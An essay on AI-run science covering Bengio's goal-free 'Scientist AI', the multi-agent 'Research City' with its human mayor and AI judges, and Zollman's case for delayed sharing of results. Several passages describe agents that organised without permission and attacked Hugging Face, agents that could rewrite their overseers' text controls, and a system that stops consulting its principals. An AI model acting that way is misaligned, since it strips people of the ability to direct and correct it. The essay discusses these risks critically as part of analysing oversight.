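*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goal in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would answer questions by estimating probabilities from those theories. The system would help people understand the world without acting in it. Bengio and colleagues argue that its predictions could also guide the design of experiments, so science wouldn't need agents trained to pursue rewards.

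The natural way to choose an experiment is to pick the one with the highest expected information, meaning the largest average reduction in entropy over the competing theories. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. In experiment A, one theory gives a 90% chance of a positive result and the other gives 10%. Either result leaves one theory with a probability of 90% and reduces the entropy to 0.33. In experiment B, the chances are 60% and 40%, and the entropy falls only to 0.67. Experiment A provides about 0.37 nats and experiment B about 0.02, so A gives more information per dollar even if it costs ten times as much.

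This rule doesn't favour medicine over astronomy, because a nat of information counts equally in both. That removes the pressure towards the direct path, but it also leaves the system unable to tell whether a question matters. Like novelty search, it could end up doing something trivial, such as counting grains of sand. People would have to choose which theories are worth separating, and that choice would determine how broad the agenda is.

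Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution. But they are arguing for a research plan, not reporting tests of a finished system. They also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm before an agent acts. A funder could use one to estimate how likely closing a field would be to delay medical advances later, although there would be the same shortage of data as for any other estimate.

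### Research City

Most of these proposals have not been implemented, but *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes an institution for AI researchers that has been built and run. Some ten thousand agents have worked in it, and it is called Research City. Asaria and colleagues designed it partly in response to the agents that had organised themselves without anyone's permission and attacked Hugging Face in July. They concluded that a large population of agents will develop some organisation anyway, so its designers should provide one.

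A human "mayor" controls a pool of computing credit and publishes calls for proposals, each with a brief, a budget and a time horizon. The calls go to laboratories of lead agents, called principal investigators. Each investigator chooses what to study and decides independently whether to propose a project or decline, and any that declines must argue against doing the work. The best proposals win credit, and each winner then directs about a hundred agents.

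The agents receive "a purpose, not a goal". A goal would direct them towards an outcome, such as a higher score. Their purpose is to be researchers who advance their field, so a negative result or a well-argued decision to stop counts as an achievement. In one test, a group had to prove tighter limits on a quantity in combinatorics, using proofs simple enough to check by hand. It failed, reported what it could verify and explained where each method got stuck. That is encouraging, but the test had no comparison group with an ordinary goal, so we can't tell whether the purpose made the difference. The city also bases each agent's reputation on successful projects, so reputation could itself become a goal.

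Three AI judges score every proposal separately. The first rates whether the method supports the claim, the second whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether the possible benefit justifies the risk. Suppose a cautious proposal scores 80, 80 and 60, and a daring one scores 70, 65 and 90. The cautious proposal wins by 80 to 67.5 on the average of the first two scores, but the daring one wins by 75 to 73.3 when the third is included.

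In practice the boldness judge scored proposals about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other two judges did. Asaria and colleagues don't know whether bold proposals were scarce or the judge was too harsh. If the judge took the same number of points off every proposal and the city averaged the scores, the harshness wouldn't change the ranking.

The city also gives its principal investigators different characters. Mavericks propose risky work that others have avoided, followers extend work that already shows results, and sceptics try to replicate or refute the city's findings. Sceptics compete for credit like everyone else but never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. If the judges can see reputations, the design adds a lottery for proposals near the funding line, so that early winners don't keep winning on reputation alone.

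The mayor began with a broad direction to improve pretraining, the stage when language models learn from large amounts of text. The laboratories soon converged on growth, a technique that builds a large model from a smaller trained one. The mayor contributed to this by basing each new call on the laboratories' latest papers, so the calls narrowed along with the research. Under a later call with no direction, agents proposed topics unrelated to growth.

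An early project had found a small benefit from growth but left open whether to count the computing used to train the small model. A different laboratory then proposed to rebuild the whole experiment and count it. The grown model had 17% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than one trained from scratch, and it took about 30% less computing to reach the same quality. Other laboratories tested the claim and didn't all agree, so the mayor opened another call to settle it. Nobody outside the city has reviewed the papers yet.

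Asaria and colleagues suspect that a central planner would have missed the accounting problem, but they haven't tested this. They plan to give the same calls and credit to a planner and to an unorganised swarm, then compare the quality of the papers, the diversity of the funded projects and the results per dollar. In the closest existing study, which used 16 agents, a network with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents with the same budget. Until someone runs the larger comparison, Research City is good evidence that such an institution can work, but not that it keeps research broad better than the alternatives do.

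It also shows how little control people might keep. Agents in the city choose the questions within each call, do the work and judge most of it, and AI judges divide the credit. The mayor controls four things: the calls, the invitations, the judges' instructions and the size of the pool. The first three are text, which the agents could learn to rewrite if someone asked them to improve the city. Asaria and colleagues therefore see the size of the pool as the natural point of human control. But a mayor who controlled only that could make the city do less research and still couldn't change what it studies.

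### Why agents shouldn't share everything at once

Research City's agents present their results at periodic conferences, so different approaches have time to develop before everyone sees which is ahead. The idea comes partly from the philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better, and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. When every scientist sees everyone's results, the group settles on a method faster but is more likely to choose the worse one. An unlucky early result can lead them all to abandon the better method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

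Suppose an old treatment helps 50% of patients and a new one helps 60%, but nobody knows the second figure. If a laboratory tries the new treatment on ten patients, there is about a 17% chance that it will help four or fewer and look worse than the old one. If every laboratory reads that result at once and gives up, the better treatment is lost. If three laboratories each finish a trial before hearing from the others, the chance that all three get a result that bad is about 0.5%.

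Zollman uses the history of stomach ulcers as an example. Some doctors suspected a bacterial cause in the early twentieth century, but a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

Sharing too little also does harm, because laboratories repeat one another's failures and learn of successes late. Zollman found that scientists who share little and hold very stubborn beliefs may never agree on the better method. A funder therefore wants scientists to try different methods long enough to test them fairly, then settle on the better one. Separating copies of one AI model may not produce even that initial variety, since the copies start with the same beliefs and could all try the same method first.

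### Losing the people who would notice

Any arrangement that leaves people some control works only if they know enough to use it. A principal who approves budgets has to notice when a field has been left out, and a judge has to tell a strange but promising proposal from a bad one. Information Matters' *in defense of human led science* (2026) argues that reviewers develop this judgment through years of practice, including their own mistakes, and warns of a "deskilling trap" when machines take over thinking tasks.

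Some scientists already guard against this. One early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limit their AI use while learning skills they will teach to future students. Ai2's researchers added that automating a familiar procedure might save an experienced scientist time, while a trainee could learn from doing it by hand. Heidari and Mohseni's test for delegation also requires a scientific community to keep the skills needed to explain and contest AI results, and to teach those skills to new researchers.

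A system that took the direct path would wear down those skills fastest in the fields it stopped funding. Suppose a country has 300 deep-sea ecologists, spread evenly over 30-year careers, and no new ones can find work. After ten years 200 remain, after twenty 100, and after thirty none. People's answers would also get worse, so a system playing an assistance game could eventually be right to stop asking them. By then its principals might still have the legal power to restore the field's budget, but they would have no one to ask whether the system had been wrong to cut it.
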